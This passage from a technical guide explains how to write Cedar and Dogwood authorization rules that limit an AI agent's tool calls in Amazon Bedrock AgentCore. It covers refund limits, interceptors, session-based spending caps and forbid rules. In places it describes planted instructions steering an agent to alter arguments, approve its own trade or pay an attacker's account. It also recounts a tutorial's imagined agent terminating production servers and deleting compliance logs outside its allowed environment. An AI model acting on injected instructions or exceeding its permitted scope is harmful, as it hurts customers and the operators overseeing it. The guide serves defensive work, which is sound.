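The new test, `amount > 0`, excludes negative refunds. Cedar's whole numbers can be negative, and −50 is less than 200, so the earlier version of the clerk's permit allows a refund of −$50. Depending on the tool's code, such a call might fail, do nothing or charge the customer $50.

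| Refund | Clerk | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| −$50 | Deny | Deny |
| $199 | Allow | Allow |
| $200 | Deny | Allow |
| $999 | Deny | Allow |
| $1,000 | Deny | Deny |

The supervisors' permit starts just above zero, even though clerks can already make the smaller refunds. Dividing the range between the roles would stop supervisors from making small refunds, and it could also leave an amount that neither role can refund. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* has a permit that lets managers and directors approve decisions when the amount is over 100,000. If a second permit let other staff approve amounts under 100,000, nobody could approve exactly 100,000.

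Even experts make mistakes at the boundary of a limit. Besides the "$500 or less" example, AWS writes the condition for transfers "up to $50,000" as `< 50000`. The Cedar documentation describes a condition containing `principal.age < 21` as true when the age is at least 21. By contrast, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* correctly turns "$2,500 or less" into `<= 2500`. The safest approach is to ask the person who owns the business rule whether the limit itself is allowed, then test one call at the limit and one on each side of it.

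Units cause more expensive mistakes, because the engine compares numbers without their units. If `process_refund` took cents and the permit still had `< 200`, clerks could refund at most $1.99 and would soon report the problem. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because every ordinary refund still works. If the tool takes dollars but the rule writer is thinking in cents and writes `< 20000`, clerks can refund up to $19,999. Checking the rule against the schema catches neither mistake, since dollars and cents are both whole numbers. An argument name such as `amount_cents` shows the unit to anyone who reads the rule.

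The type of number matters too. AgentCore turns an argument that the tool declares as `integer` into a Long, Cedar's whole-number type, and one declared as `number` into a Decimal, which allows up to four digits after the point. The operator `<` can compare two Longs but not two Decimals. For a Decimal, the clerk's limit becomes:

```
context.input.amount.lessThan(decimal("200.00"))
```

Writing `decimal("200")` would cause an error, because Cedar requires a decimal point with a digit on each side. The same tool's arguments can also have different types in different systems. Cedar's open-source schema generator turns `number` into a Long unless the user configures it to produce a Decimal, so a rule that passes validation in one system may fail in another.

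If the tool declares the amount as text, a rule can't set a numerical limit on it. The Cedar documentation explains that the validator accepts `decimal()` only around fixed text, such as `"200.00"`, and not around an argument. The retailer's tool takes whole dollars, so it can't refund $149.50. Taking the amount in whole cents would solve this and let the rules keep the simple `<`.

### Other common conditions

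**Permitted values.** Suppose `apply_discount` takes a percentage and a reason, and supervisors may give discounts only for late or damaged orders:

```
["late", "damaged"].contains(context.input.reason) &&
context.input.percent > 0 &&
context.input.percent <= 20
```

The comparison is case-sensitive, so `Late` doesn't match, and Cedar has no function that converts text to lower case. Cedar's *Security requirement* explains that the designers deliberately left such functions out, partly because they make rules harder to analyse mathematically, and that applications should put inputs into a standard form before asking for a decision. An unexpected spelling in a permit leads to a refusal that somebody will notice, but a forbid that lists banned values will fail to block the call.

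**Required field.** In AWS's sample refund tool, the order number and the amount are compulsory but the reason is optional. If every refund needed a reason, the retailer could make that argument compulsory in the tool. A condition is more useful when only some calls need it, such as a supervisor's refunds of $500 or more:

```
context.input.amount < 500 ||
(context.input has reason && context.input.reason != "")
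```

`has` tests whether the argument is present. An empty string counts as present, so the condition also checks that the reason isn't empty. The condition produces a record for a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the refund was justified, because a model that has to supply a reason may make one up.

**Wall-clock window.** A rule can read the current time from `context.system.now`, which the policy engine supplies. The model can't alter it. AWS's *時間型政策支援*, a Chinese-language page on time-based rules, explains that all times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and that the engine can't convert time zones. An office in New York that wants refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in winter would write:

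```
context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("14h") &&
context.system.now.toTime() < duration("22h")
```

When the clocks change in spring, this window becomes 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. local time, so somebody has to edit the rule twice a year. For a Los Angeles office, the winter window runs from 17:00 to 01:00 UTC. No time of day is both after 17:00 and before 01:00, so that rule needs `||` instead of `&&`. Some engines handle time zones better. For example, the company Turnkey has a policy engine that controls who may sign digital transactions. Its rules can include a time zone, and the engine adjusts for daylight saving automatically.

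Date ranges are easiest to get right when they include the start and exclude the end. For example, a sale that runs through March should end before `2027-04-01T00:00:00Z`. AWS's example for January ends before 23:59:59 on the 31st, which leaves out the last second of the month. One second hardly matters, but making the same mistake with whole dates leaves out the last day.

**Matching identifier.** An agent that customers use themselves should reach only their own records. HKU SPACE AI Hub describes an agent of this kind in *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which schedules medical appointments and handles patient data. If the retailer opened `get_order` to customers, the permit could compare an argument with a claim:

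```
principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id")
```

A planted instruction can change the argument but not the signed claim, so the model can't get another customer's records by changing `customer_id`. This works only if the tool uses `customer_id` to find the record. If `get_order` also takes an order number and looks up the order by that number alone, the model can send the right `customer_id` with another customer's order number. The tool should search for an order that matches both.

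### Missing arguments and claims

Reading an argument that isn't there causes an error. In the schema that Cedar's generator produces, a question mark shows which arguments are optional. Cedar (2025) gives the example of a time-booking tool with a compulsory `hours_needed` and an optional `priority`:

```
"hours_needed": Long,
"priority"?: Long
```

A rule that reads `priority` must first check that the argument is present, with `context.input has priority &&` before the expression that reads it. AgentCore's validator rejects a rule without this test. Where validation is optional, such a rule can be deployed, and Cedar skips it whenever the argument is missing.

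The blog One Cloud Please gives an example of a skipped forbid letting a call through. A permit allows everything, and a forbid blocks calls from outside the administrators' network. A field called `viaAdminNetwork` records whether the call came from that network. When the field is missing, the forbid causes an error and is skipped, so the permit allows the call. The corrected forbid applies unless the field is present and true, so a call without the field is refused.

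The rule writer must also decide what should happen when a value is missing, because a presence test alone doesn't settle it. Suppose orders may ship only to the United States and Canada, and `update_address` has an optional `country`:

| Rule | Country missing | Country is `FR` |
|---|---|---|
| Permit when `country` is present and is `US` or `CA` | No permit, so deny | Deny |
| Forbid unless `country` is present and is `US` or `CA` | Deny | Deny |
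| Forbid when `country` is present and is `FR` | Not forbidden | Deny |

All three rules pass validation. The last one lets an order through if the model leaves out the country and another rule permits the call. It also has no effect on countries it doesn't list.

Claims need the same care. If the login server stops sending `role`, the refund permits match no one and clerks can't issue refunds, which is inconvenient but safe. Permits should name the roles they accept. A permit with `principal.getTag("role") != "viewer"` is riskier because, although it still requires a role, it would accept a misspelled one or one that the retailer creates next year for temporary staff.

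### What AgentCore's schema can express

AgentCore's generated schema determines which conditions a rule can contain. AWS lists `context.input` as the only context available to ordinary rules, but its authoring guide also uses `context.system.now`. In practice, then, a rule can read the call's arguments, the current time and the caller's claims.

| Condition | Possible in an ordinary rule? |
|---|---|
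| Compare a whole number with a limit | Yes, with `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` |
| Compare a decimal with a limit | Yes, with functions such as `lessThan` |
| Compare two arguments of the same type | Yes |
| Accept a value only if it is in a list | Yes, with `contains` |
| Match part of a text | Only with `like` and the wildcard `*` |
| Require one letter followed by four digits | No, because Cedar has no regular expressions |
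| Convert text from an argument into a number | No |
| Test the local time | No, only UTC |
| Test what the tool returned | No, this needs a guardrail condition |
| Look up an order in a database | No |

The `*` wildcard matches any number of characters, including none, so `context.input.order_id like "A-*"` accepts `A-1042`, but also `A-` and `A-1042; cancel all`. If the format of an order number matters, the tool should check it.

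The length of a list is also limited, because AWS allows at most 10 KB per rule. An order number with its quotation marks, comma and space takes about 10 bytes, so a rule can hold roughly a thousand of them. This is enough for a list of countries or discount reasons, but a list of customers belongs in a database.

Validation against the schema catches misspelled argument names and comparisons between values of different types. In an example from the Cedar documentation, the validator flags a rule that reads `numberOfLatpops` when the schema has `numberOfLaptops`. Validation can't determine whether the value supplied for an argument is true.

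### When the condition tests the wrong argument

*AgentCore Policy*, a tutorial by Arroyo, shows how to secure an agent that manages a company's servers. The agent has tools to restart services, terminate servers, delete old logs and read performance figures. The tutorial opens with an imagined incident in which the agent shuts down 15 production servers because they look idle, even though the company told it to work only in staging, the environment for testing changes.

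Arroyo's remedy is a permit for `terminate_instance` that requires the argument `environment` to be `staging` or `dev`. The call also contains `instance_id`, which identifies the server. His tests include one harmless call and one dangerous call, and the rule gives the right answer to both. They leave out the mismatched call in the last row:

| `environment` | `instance_id` | Decision | Among Arroyo's tests? |
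|---|---|---|---|
| `dev` | `i-test123` | Allow | Yes |
| `production` | `i-prod456` | Deny | Yes |
| `dev` | `i-prod456` | Allow | No |

An instance identifier is enough to find a server on AWS, so the last call terminates a production server unless the tool itself compares the two arguments.

The failures that Arroyo describes would likely produce this call too. In one, an agent loses track of which environment it is working in during a long conversation. In another, it mixes up two database addresses and changes production by mistake. An agent that wrongly believes it is working in staging will write `staging`, and the permit will match. The rule therefore stops an agent from changing a production server only if the agent labels the server correctly.

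The same condition probably works for `restart_service`, which takes an environment and a service name, such as `api-gateway`. A service with that name may exist in every environment. If the tool uses `environment` to decide which copy to restart, a call with a false value restarts only the staging copy.

Arroyo's permit for `clean_logs` requires only that the call name a log group, so it allows the agent to delete any group, including the compliance records the agent deletes in the opening story.

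To find this weakness, a rule writer can take each argument that a condition checks and ask what the tool would do if the value were false. `process_refund` pays the amount it receives, so an agent gains nothing by giving a false one. `terminate_instance` may ignore the environment argument, and then checking it doesn't protect against a mislabelled server. To find out, the rule writer can call the tool in a test environment with arguments that contradict each other.

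### Testing facts instead of the model's description

One remedy is to drop the `environment` argument and infer the environment from the server's identifier. If the company gave its servers names such as `stg-web-1`, the permit could test `context.input.server like "stg-*"`, and the tool would act on the same name that the engine tested. The naming scheme would have to be reliable, since a production server called `stg-old` would also match. If the company used AWS's own instance identifiers, which don't indicate the environment, the permit would need a list of approved servers, and somebody would have to update it whenever a server was replaced.

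The company can also restrict the permissions under which the tool runs. Arroyo shows an AWS access rule that lets the tool terminate only servers with the tag `staging`. He considers this inadequate because people forget tags or get them wrong, and because an agent might be able to change them. These problems are real, but the access rule checks the server's actual tag, while his permit checks the model's description of the server. The access rule would refuse the mismatched call unless the production server was wrongly tagged `staging`, and it would also protect servers with no tag. A better solution would be to keep this rule and stop the agent from editing tags.

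Another remedy is to look up the fact and add it to the call before the engine evaluates the rules. AgentCore can do this with a request interceptor, a small program that the gateway runs first and can change the arguments. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an insurance company whose users in the European Union may not open individual claim records. The interceptor looks up each user's location and writes it into the arguments as `geography`, replacing any value the model wrote. One forbid rule then blocks individual records for users marked `EU`, and another blocks every tool for users marked `RESTRICTED`.

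This example handles missing facts badly. If the interceptor can't find a user, it sets `geography` to `UNKNOWN`. Neither forbid matches that value, and a broad permit allows everything else, so an EU user who is missing from the table can open individual records. The forbids also don't apply if `geography` is absent. The deployment script temporarily detaches the interceptors, so running it on a live gateway with these rules would disable the location limits until the interceptors were reattached. A permit that requires `geography` to be present and have an approved value would refuse the call when the value is missing or `UNKNOWN`.

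Suppose the retailer decides that clerks may refund ordinary customers but not business accounts. The engine can't find the type of account from an order number, but an interceptor can:

```python
arguments.pop("verified_account", None)
order = orders.get(arguments.get("order_id"))
if order is not None:
    arguments["verified_account"] = order.account_type
```

The first line discards any value that the model wrote, and the rest adds the real one if the order exists. The clerk's refund permit then needs two more tests:

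```
context.input has verified_account &&
context.input.verified_account == "consumer"
```

The tool has to declare `verified_account` as an optional argument, because the schema contains only declared arguments. The model can therefore fill it in too. If somebody detaches the interceptor, the engine will test the model's value, and the rule will look the same. The next rule writer can see from the prefix `verified_` that the value depends on an interceptor. The tool could also refuse calls that didn't pass through the interceptor, if the retailer gives it a way to recognise them.

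Outside AgentCore, applications that use Cedar can keep trusted facts separate from the model's arguments. Cedar's schema generator lets developers define a separate part of the context, called `session` in its example, for facts such as the caller's network address. The application fills in this part, so the values in `context.session` don't come from the model. In AgentCore, the interceptor's facts and the model's arguments are both in `context.input`.

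Some trusted facts don't need an interceptor. Cedar's best practices advise against using the context for information about the principal. A user's location or department can instead be a claim in the login token, where the model can't change it. Interceptors are more useful for facts about an order or a server, which the login server doesn't need to store. They also add delay, because an interceptor has to start and carry out its lookup, while HKU SPACE AI Hub puts Cedar's evaluation time at under a millisecond. Changing an interceptor's code also means deploying it again.

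The remaining remedy is to have the tool check the fact. `terminate_instance` can read a server's tag immediately before terminating the server, and `process_refund` can look up the order's age and total. The check then applies whichever route a call takes to the tool, and there is less time for the fact to change between the check and the action. But the engine will log Allow for a call that the tool then refuses, so an auditor needs the tool's log as well. Log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions without blocking calls, won't reveal those refusals either.

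The retailer should check limits that apply to everyone, such as the maximum age of an order, inside the tool. An interceptor is better suited to checking the account type, because the result has to be combined with the caller's role. For terminating servers, where one mistake can be very expensive, the company should restrict the tool's own permissions even if the gateway also checks the call. A check inside `process_refund` can also stop a second refund on the same order, but limiting how much a clerk's agent refunds across ten orders requires a condition on earlier calls.

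## Limits that depend on earlier calls in the session

Ordinary Cedar rules are stateless, so each decision depends only on the current call. A clerk's agent could issue six refunds of $199 in a row, and the engine would allow them all because each is under the clerk's $200 limit. The total would be $1,194, more than even a supervisor may refund in a single call. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same gap in purchasing, where an agent places a series of orders, each under the approval threshold, and nothing compares the total with the budget.

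Since August 2026, AgentCore has also accepted temporal conditions, which check earlier calls in the same session. Rule writers express them in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, inside a block that begins `when temporal`.

### What the engine records

According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a tool call can leave up to three kinds of event in the history:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | Contents |
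|---|---|---|
| `request` | The engine authorizes the call | The arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's result |
| `error` | The engine denies the call, or the tool fails | The arguments |

Each event also identifies the caller. A `response` event contains only the result fields that the tool declares, so rules can't test the result of a tool that declares none.

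The history belongs to a policy session, a group of calls from one caller that share a session ID. The agent's software makes up the ID and sends it with every call. This condition searches the session for an earlier look-up:

```
formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___get_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id
  }
```

The condition is true if `get_order` returned successfully in the last hour for the order in the current call. The field before each colon comes from the earlier event, and the value after it comes from the current call. AWS always requires the `eventResource` line, which limits the search to this gateway.

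The window is rolling, so with a 24-hour window, a refund made at 3 p.m. on Monday stops counting at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, not at midnight. AWS limits windows to 24 hours, so a temporal rule can't enforce a weekly budget. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add windows tied to calendar time.

### A running total and a cap on calls

Suppose the retailer decides that a clerk's refunds may total at most $1,000 in 24 hours. The clerk's permit can stay as it is if the retailer adds a forbid:

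```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund"::request{
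           eventResource: resource,
           input.amount: dollars
         } && tp(t)))) == spent
    && spent > 1000
}
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk"
};
```

For each matching request, `dollars` takes the amount and `t` takes the event's place in the history. Including `t` makes two refunds of $199 count as two entries. The sum also includes the call that the engine is deciding:

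| Refund | Total including this call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First to fifth, $199 each | $199, $398, $597, $796, $995 | Allow |
| Sixth, $199 | $1,194 | Deny |
| Seventh, $5 | $1,000 | Allow |

The result in the last row depends on the denied refund leaving only an `error` event, as AWS documents. This is worth testing on a real gateway, because if denied calls counted, one mistaken request for $900 would use up most of a clerk's daily refund limit.

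A cap on the number of calls has the same shape, with `count` in place of `sum`. This block, in a forbid on `process_refund`, stops the fourth refund in ten minutes:

```
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 10m
        (AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund"::request{
           eventResource: resource
         } && tp(t)))) == n
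    && n > 3
}
```

A limit of three refunds, each under $200, also keeps the total below $600, but it would block a fourth refund of even $5. A spending limit over a short window mostly restricts how fast money goes out. If the retailer allowed $1,000 in any five minutes, a clerk's agent could still pay out about $96,000 in an eight-hour shift.

It helps to tell the agent which limit it has hit. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, which also uses Dogwood. In one example, an agent can post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait before retrying.

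### Attempts or completed calls

The total above adds up `request` events. Adding up `response` events looks more accurate, since only completed refunds cost money, but it fails when calls overlap. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap:

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
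| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

If an agent sends three transfers at once, the engine may decide whether to allow the third before any has finished. A session limit that sums the amounts in earlier responses would still have a total of zero, so it would miss the first two transfers. Agents often send several calls at once, so this can happen without an attacker.

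Counting requests also has a drawback. If the payment provider is down and five refunds of $199 fail, they still use up $995 of the clerk's budget, although no customer has received anything. For a limit on money, this mistake is better than letting too much through, because the clerk can ask a supervisor for help, but the retailer may not get an overpayment back.

Some rules have to use `response`. Suppose the retailer wanted at least a minute between refunds and wrote a forbid rule that applies if a refund request occurred in the last minute. The current call counts as such a request, so the rule would block every refund. AWS's version checks for a completed call instead.

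### Approval before a refund

The retailer might let clerks give larger refunds if a supervisor agrees. This needs a new tool, here called `request_approval`, which sends the order number and amount to a supervisor and returns her answer in a field called `approved`. Clerks need a permit to call it, since a denied call never produces a `response`. They also need a second permit for `process_refund`, with the usual scope and these conditions:

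```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.order_id: context.input.order_id
   }
  since within 1h
   AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___request_approval"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
     input.amount: context.input.amount,
     output.approved: true
   }
}
when {
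  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

The part after `since` requires that this exact order and amount was approved in the last hour. The part before it, which begins with `!` for "not", requires that no refund on the order has completed since that approval, so each approval works only once.

The field the rule checks for approval matters more than the operators it uses. The rule tests `output.approved`, which the tool returns. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* instead tests `input.status: "approved"` in its banking agent example. The model writes a tool's inputs, so if the agent can call that tool, a planted instruction could make the agent approve its own trade.

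A supervisor also can't approve a refund by calling a tool from her own session, because AgentCore keeps each caller's history separate, even if two callers use the same session ID. Her answer has to reach the clerk's session as a tool's result. A rule can't require two different approvers by counting approvals either, because, as AWS points out, `count` counts events rather than people.

Two refunds sent at the same moment could both use one approval, since neither has completed when the engine checks the other. AWS says a session handles only one authorization request at a time, but both refunds could still be allowed if the second decision comes before the first refund finishes. The check inside `process_refund` that stops a second refund on the same order is therefore still necessary.

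### Paying only an account that a look-up returned

Models sometimes invent or alter an account number between two steps. AWS's remedy is to permit a payment only if an earlier look-up returned the account. For a bank whose agent has the tools `find_account` and `send_payment`, the permit for `send_payment` would contain this condition:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"BankTools___find_account"::response{
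      eventResource: resource,
      output.account_id: context.input.pay_to
    }
}
```

If the agent looks up one account and then tries to pay another, the engine refuses the transfer. The condition checks only that the bank's system returned the account, not that it is the right one to pay. An attacker who is also a customer could plant an instruction for the agent to look up his account and then pay it.

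The banking article attempts a similar rule for portfolios, but its condition compares the client profiles named in the two calls and doesn't check the portfolio, so a trade with the right profile but the wrong portfolio would pass.

That article also shows how one temporal permit can allow a trade that another was meant to block. It writes several limits on `execute_trade` as separate permits, including a fresh market price, a $60,000 total and approval for trades of $25,000 or more. A trade has to satisfy only one permit, so a $15,000 trade, which needs no approval, goes through even after the total has passed $60,000. The permit for the total also wrongly adds up a cost field from price look-ups instead of trades. Another permit is backwards and allows trades only when the human adviser has been absent for 15 minutes.

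Each limit works if it is a separate forbid rule, or if a single permit rule contains all the conditions. A single permit can hold only a few limits, because AWS allows at most three temporal operators per rule. AWS also allows at most 25 temporal rules per engine, which a retailer with many roles and tools could reach quickly. Temporal rules control the agent only if the gateway and all its tools are in the same AWS account and region.

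### Who decides when a session starts

Each new session ID starts with an empty history. If the support agent uses a new ID for each conversation, a clerk can spend $1,000 in one chat and another $1,000 in the next. AWS warns that such a cap is not a security control against a caller who chooses the session ID.

The model can't reset the total just by writing a tool call, because the surrounding software puts the ID in a header. The retailer should therefore generate the ID on its own server rather than in the clerk's browser. If the clerk's request reaches an agent on AgentCore's hosting service through the gateway, AWS passes on the ID in a signed token that the agent's code can't alter.

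AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* compares four ways to assign IDs:

| New ID for each | Effect on limits |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Limits restart with every chat. AWS recommends this as the starting point |
| Task | Limits cover one piece of work, and the software must track which task each call belongs to |
| User | Limits cover all of a person's chats, including unrelated work |
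| Request | There is never any history, so temporal rules have nothing to evaluate |

For the $1,000 limit, the retailer needs one session ID per user. Making the ID from the clerk's number and the date, such as `clerk-17-2026-12-05`, would also restart the budget at midnight. But each call carries only one session ID, so every temporal rule that applies to the call uses the same history. For example, a hospital might forbid its agent to send outside messages after reading a patient's chart. If each conversation were its own session, the ban would end with the conversation, but with one session per user, reading a chart in the morning could block messages about unrelated matters all day.

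Changing a temporal rule also resets the totals. AgentCore ends every open session on that engine because the old history may not fit the new rules. Further calls in those sessions fail with a conflict error until the software starts a new session. If the retailer edits a rule at noon, a clerk who has already refunded $900 can refund another $1,000 that day. The software needs a way to change the session ID, such as adding a version number at the end, because an ID that varies only by date would still match the ended session.

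According to AWS's documentation, a call with no session ID fails if the engine contains a temporal rule, but according to AWS's banking article, the gateway generates an ID for it. A generated ID would give each such call an empty history, so the retailer should send a call without the session ID header to check which happens.

### Other ways to keep a total

The retailer could also keep the total in the refund database, have an interceptor add it to each call, or use the rate limits that AWS added to the gateway in August.

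| Method | Does a new session reset it? | Does it include refunds made outside the gateway? | What happens when calls arrive together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal rule | Yes | No | Holds if it counts requests |
| Counter in the refund database | No | Yes | Holds if checking and recording are one transaction |
| Total added by an interceptor | No | Yes | Two calls may both see the old total |
| Gateway rate limit | No | No | Limits requests, not dollars |

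The database is the best place to enforce a limit that must hold, and the limit can cover a week or a month. But the retailer must reliably pass the clerk's identity to the tool, and a limit in the tool's code is harder to audit. This approach also works less well for rules that span several tools, such as the hospital's ban on messages.

An interceptor can keep the limit in the rules without any temporal condition. It looks up the clerk's total for the day and writes it into the arguments, and the permit then tests it:

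```
context.input has verified_refunded_today &&
context.input.verified_refunded_today + context.input.amount <= 1000
```

Gateway rate limits cap how many requests a user makes, how many tokens a model processes for that user and how long the user's connections stay open. They apply per second or per minute, which helps against an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool, but they are a poor substitute for a budget. An agent limited to one refund a minute could still make 480 refunds of $199 in an eight-hour shift, for a total of $95,520.

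The retailer would do best to enforce the daily limit in its database and use temporal rules for the order of steps. It could also keep the temporal total so that the engine can refuse a refund before the call reaches the tool.

### What rules lose when they depend on history

Plain Cedar gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request and rules. With temporal rules, the same $199 refund may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, so an auditor needs the session's history to explain a decision. Evaluation can also take longer as the history grows.

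The larger drawback of temporal conditions is that they limit formal analysis, which proves mathematically what a rule set allows for every possible request. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. The engine turns each temporal condition into an extra context field and fills it from the history before Cedar decides. Cedar's tools can analyse the rule that uses the field, but not the history that determines its value.

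Some results survive if the retailer keeps its permits stateless and uses temporal conditions only in forbids. Let *F*ₕ be the calls that the temporal forbids cover after history *h*. Then

*P* \ (*F* ∪ *F*ₕ) ⊆ *P* \ *F*

for every history. If an analysis of the ordinary rules proves that clerks can never export customers, adding temporal forbids can't make that false. A proof that clerks can always refund $150 would no longer hold, because the total might already be too high. A temporal permit, such as the one for approvals, can enlarge what is allowed, so it needs separate testing.

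New tools may help with limits that depend on earlier calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service, now in preview, that finds conflicts between rules before deploying them to AgentCore or Strands Box, but the article doesn't mention temporal conditions. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine with memory and machine-checked proofs about its design.

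Outside AgentCore, a team also has to find an engine and maintain the history. AWS released Dogwood with an open-source reference interpreter, but intends it for learning and testing, not for authorizing real calls. AWS has since introduced the Dogwood Local Engine on its Open Source Blog. Strands Box uses this engine, but is still a developer preview. With any engine, the team needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. Because the history contains the arguments of past calls, the team has to decide how long to keep it.

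In Strands Box, the history also omits an agent's reads and writes of any file the developer lets it access directly. A rule that blocks network requests after the agent reads customer data would then not take effect if the data were in such a file, so Zorz advises routing access to these files through the sandbox's monitored interpreters.

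## Deciding which rules should be forbids

The retailer has put most of its limits in permits, such as the clerks' $200 ceiling, and a few in forbids, such as the cap on their daily total. Either kind of rule can stop a $250 refund, so a quick test may show no difference between them, but they behave differently when somebody adds another rule.

### What a new rule can change

The engine allows the calls in *P* \ *F*, which are those that a permit covers and no forbid covers. Let *N* be the calls that a new rule covers. A new permit adds them to *P*, and a new forbid adds them to *F*:

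(*P* ∪ *N*) \ *F* ⊇ *P* \ *F*

*P* \ (*F* ∪ *N*) ⊆ *P* \ *F*

Adding a permit can therefore only widen what the engine allows, and adding a forbid can only narrow it. It follows that a limit in one permit holds only while no other permit covers the same call. Suppose the retailer wants clerks to handle returns quickly after the holidays, and somebody adds a permit for `process_refund` with these conditions:

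```
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input has reason &&
  context.input.reason == "holiday return"
};
```

The clerks' original permit still contains `< 200`, but a clerk's agent can now refund any amount if it gives that reason, and the model writes the reason. An auditor who read only the original permit would think the limit still held.

Suppose the permits that cover clerks' refunds have ceilings *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, and the forbids that cover them start at *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. Clerks can then refund any amount below

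min(max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₘ), *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

Clerks can issue refunds up to the highest limit in any permit that applies to them, unless a forbid blocks the amount. The holiday permit has no limit, so it removes the clerks' $200 limit. If the engine also had a forbid on refunds of $5,000 or more, clerks could issue only refunds under $5,000.

A new permit can't relax a forbid, so anyone who wants an exception has to edit or delete the forbid. Cedar's documentation calls forbids guardrails for this reason, and points out that people can read them independently of any permits "created now or in the future".

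| Change to the rules | Effect on what the engine allows |
|---|---|
| Add a permit or loosen its conditions | The same or more |
| Remove a permit or tighten its conditions | The same or less |
| Add a forbid or make it cover more calls | The same or less |
| Remove a forbid or add an exception to it | The same or more |

A reviewer with little time should check new permits and deleted forbids most carefully, because only changes that widen access can let a harmful call through.

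### Would anyone ever need an exception?

An invariant is a restriction that must hold whatever permits exist now or later, and it belongs in a forbid. To recognise one, the rule writer can ask whoever owns the business rule whether anyone, in any role, would ever need an exception. Exceptions that staff can make in the ordinary administration software don't count, because they never reach the gateway.

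| Restriction | Who might need an exception? | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended users can't call any tool | Nobody | Yes |
| No refunds on orders older than 90 days | Nobody, if the returns policy is strict | Yes |
| No refunds of $5,000 or more | Nobody, because the finance department handles these itself | Yes |
| No refunds of $200 or more | Supervisors, every day | No |

**Suspended users.** AWS's sample forbid for a suspended user compares the `username` claim with a fixed name. If her token has no `username`, the forbid doesn't apply to her. The retailer can avoid this by naming the caller in the scope:

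```
forbid(
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"clerk-17",
  action,
  resource
);
```

The login server should disable her account too, but a token it has already issued may stay valid until it expires. The forbid also stops calls that use such a token.

**Old orders.** The 90-day limit passes the test, although `process_refund` is still the better place to check it. The retailer should think about rare cases before calling the limit an invariant. If it had to recall a dangerous heater, for example, it might owe refunds on orders from years ago. Staff could issue those in the administration software, or the forbid could exempt recalled products.

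**Very large refunds.** Supervisors can refund less than $1,000, so a forbid at $5,000 would change nothing today. It would limit the damage from a later mistake such as the holiday permit. Negative refunds pass the test as well, and one rule can block both:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
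)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 0 ||
  context.input.amount >= 5000
};
```

The gap between $1,000 and $5,000 deliberately leaves room for new limits. If the retailer later creates regional managers with a $3,000 limit, it needs only a new permit. With a forbid at $1,000, it would have to edit the forbid too. The scope has a bare `principal` instead of `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser`, so the rule also covers callers that the gateway identifies through AWS accounts.

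The clerks' $200 refund limit belongs in the permit because it isn't an invariant. A forbid on every refund of $200 or more would stop supervisors from doing their job. Even a forbid restricted to clerks would be a problem, because the retailer may let clerks refund up to $1,000 once a supervisor approves, and the forbid would override the permit that allows this.

Exports and deletions through the agent pass the test for a forbid, because staff can do both elsewhere. Default deny already blocks them, but a forbid on each would have kept them blocked when a hurried rule writer gave supervisors a permit for every tool.

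That permit was dangerous because it left the action open, but an open action in a forbid is often sensible. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes a platform for agents that also uses Cedar. Each of the platform's action groups covers one verb, such as `get`, for every type of resource, including types the platform adds later. The platform won't save a permit for a whole group unless the permit names a resource type. Forbids don't have to name one, because covering new types can only make a forbid refuse more requests.

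On some platforms, a broad forbid can stop an administrator from correcting it. One of Redpanda's examples forbids users to do anything unless they connect from one of two networks. That includes editing rules, so an administrator on another network couldn't correct the forbid until she switched to one of those two. AgentCore's rules cover calls to tools on the gateway, so a broad forbid there wouldn't stop an administrator from editing rules through AWS.

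### Stopping tools in an emergency

Suppose a fault makes `process_refund` pay every customer twice. The retailer needs to stop the tool immediately and restore it when the fault is fixed. Nobody should have an exception during the incident, so the retailer can use a temporary forbid rule.

AWS's examples include a stop for one tool and one for every tool:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
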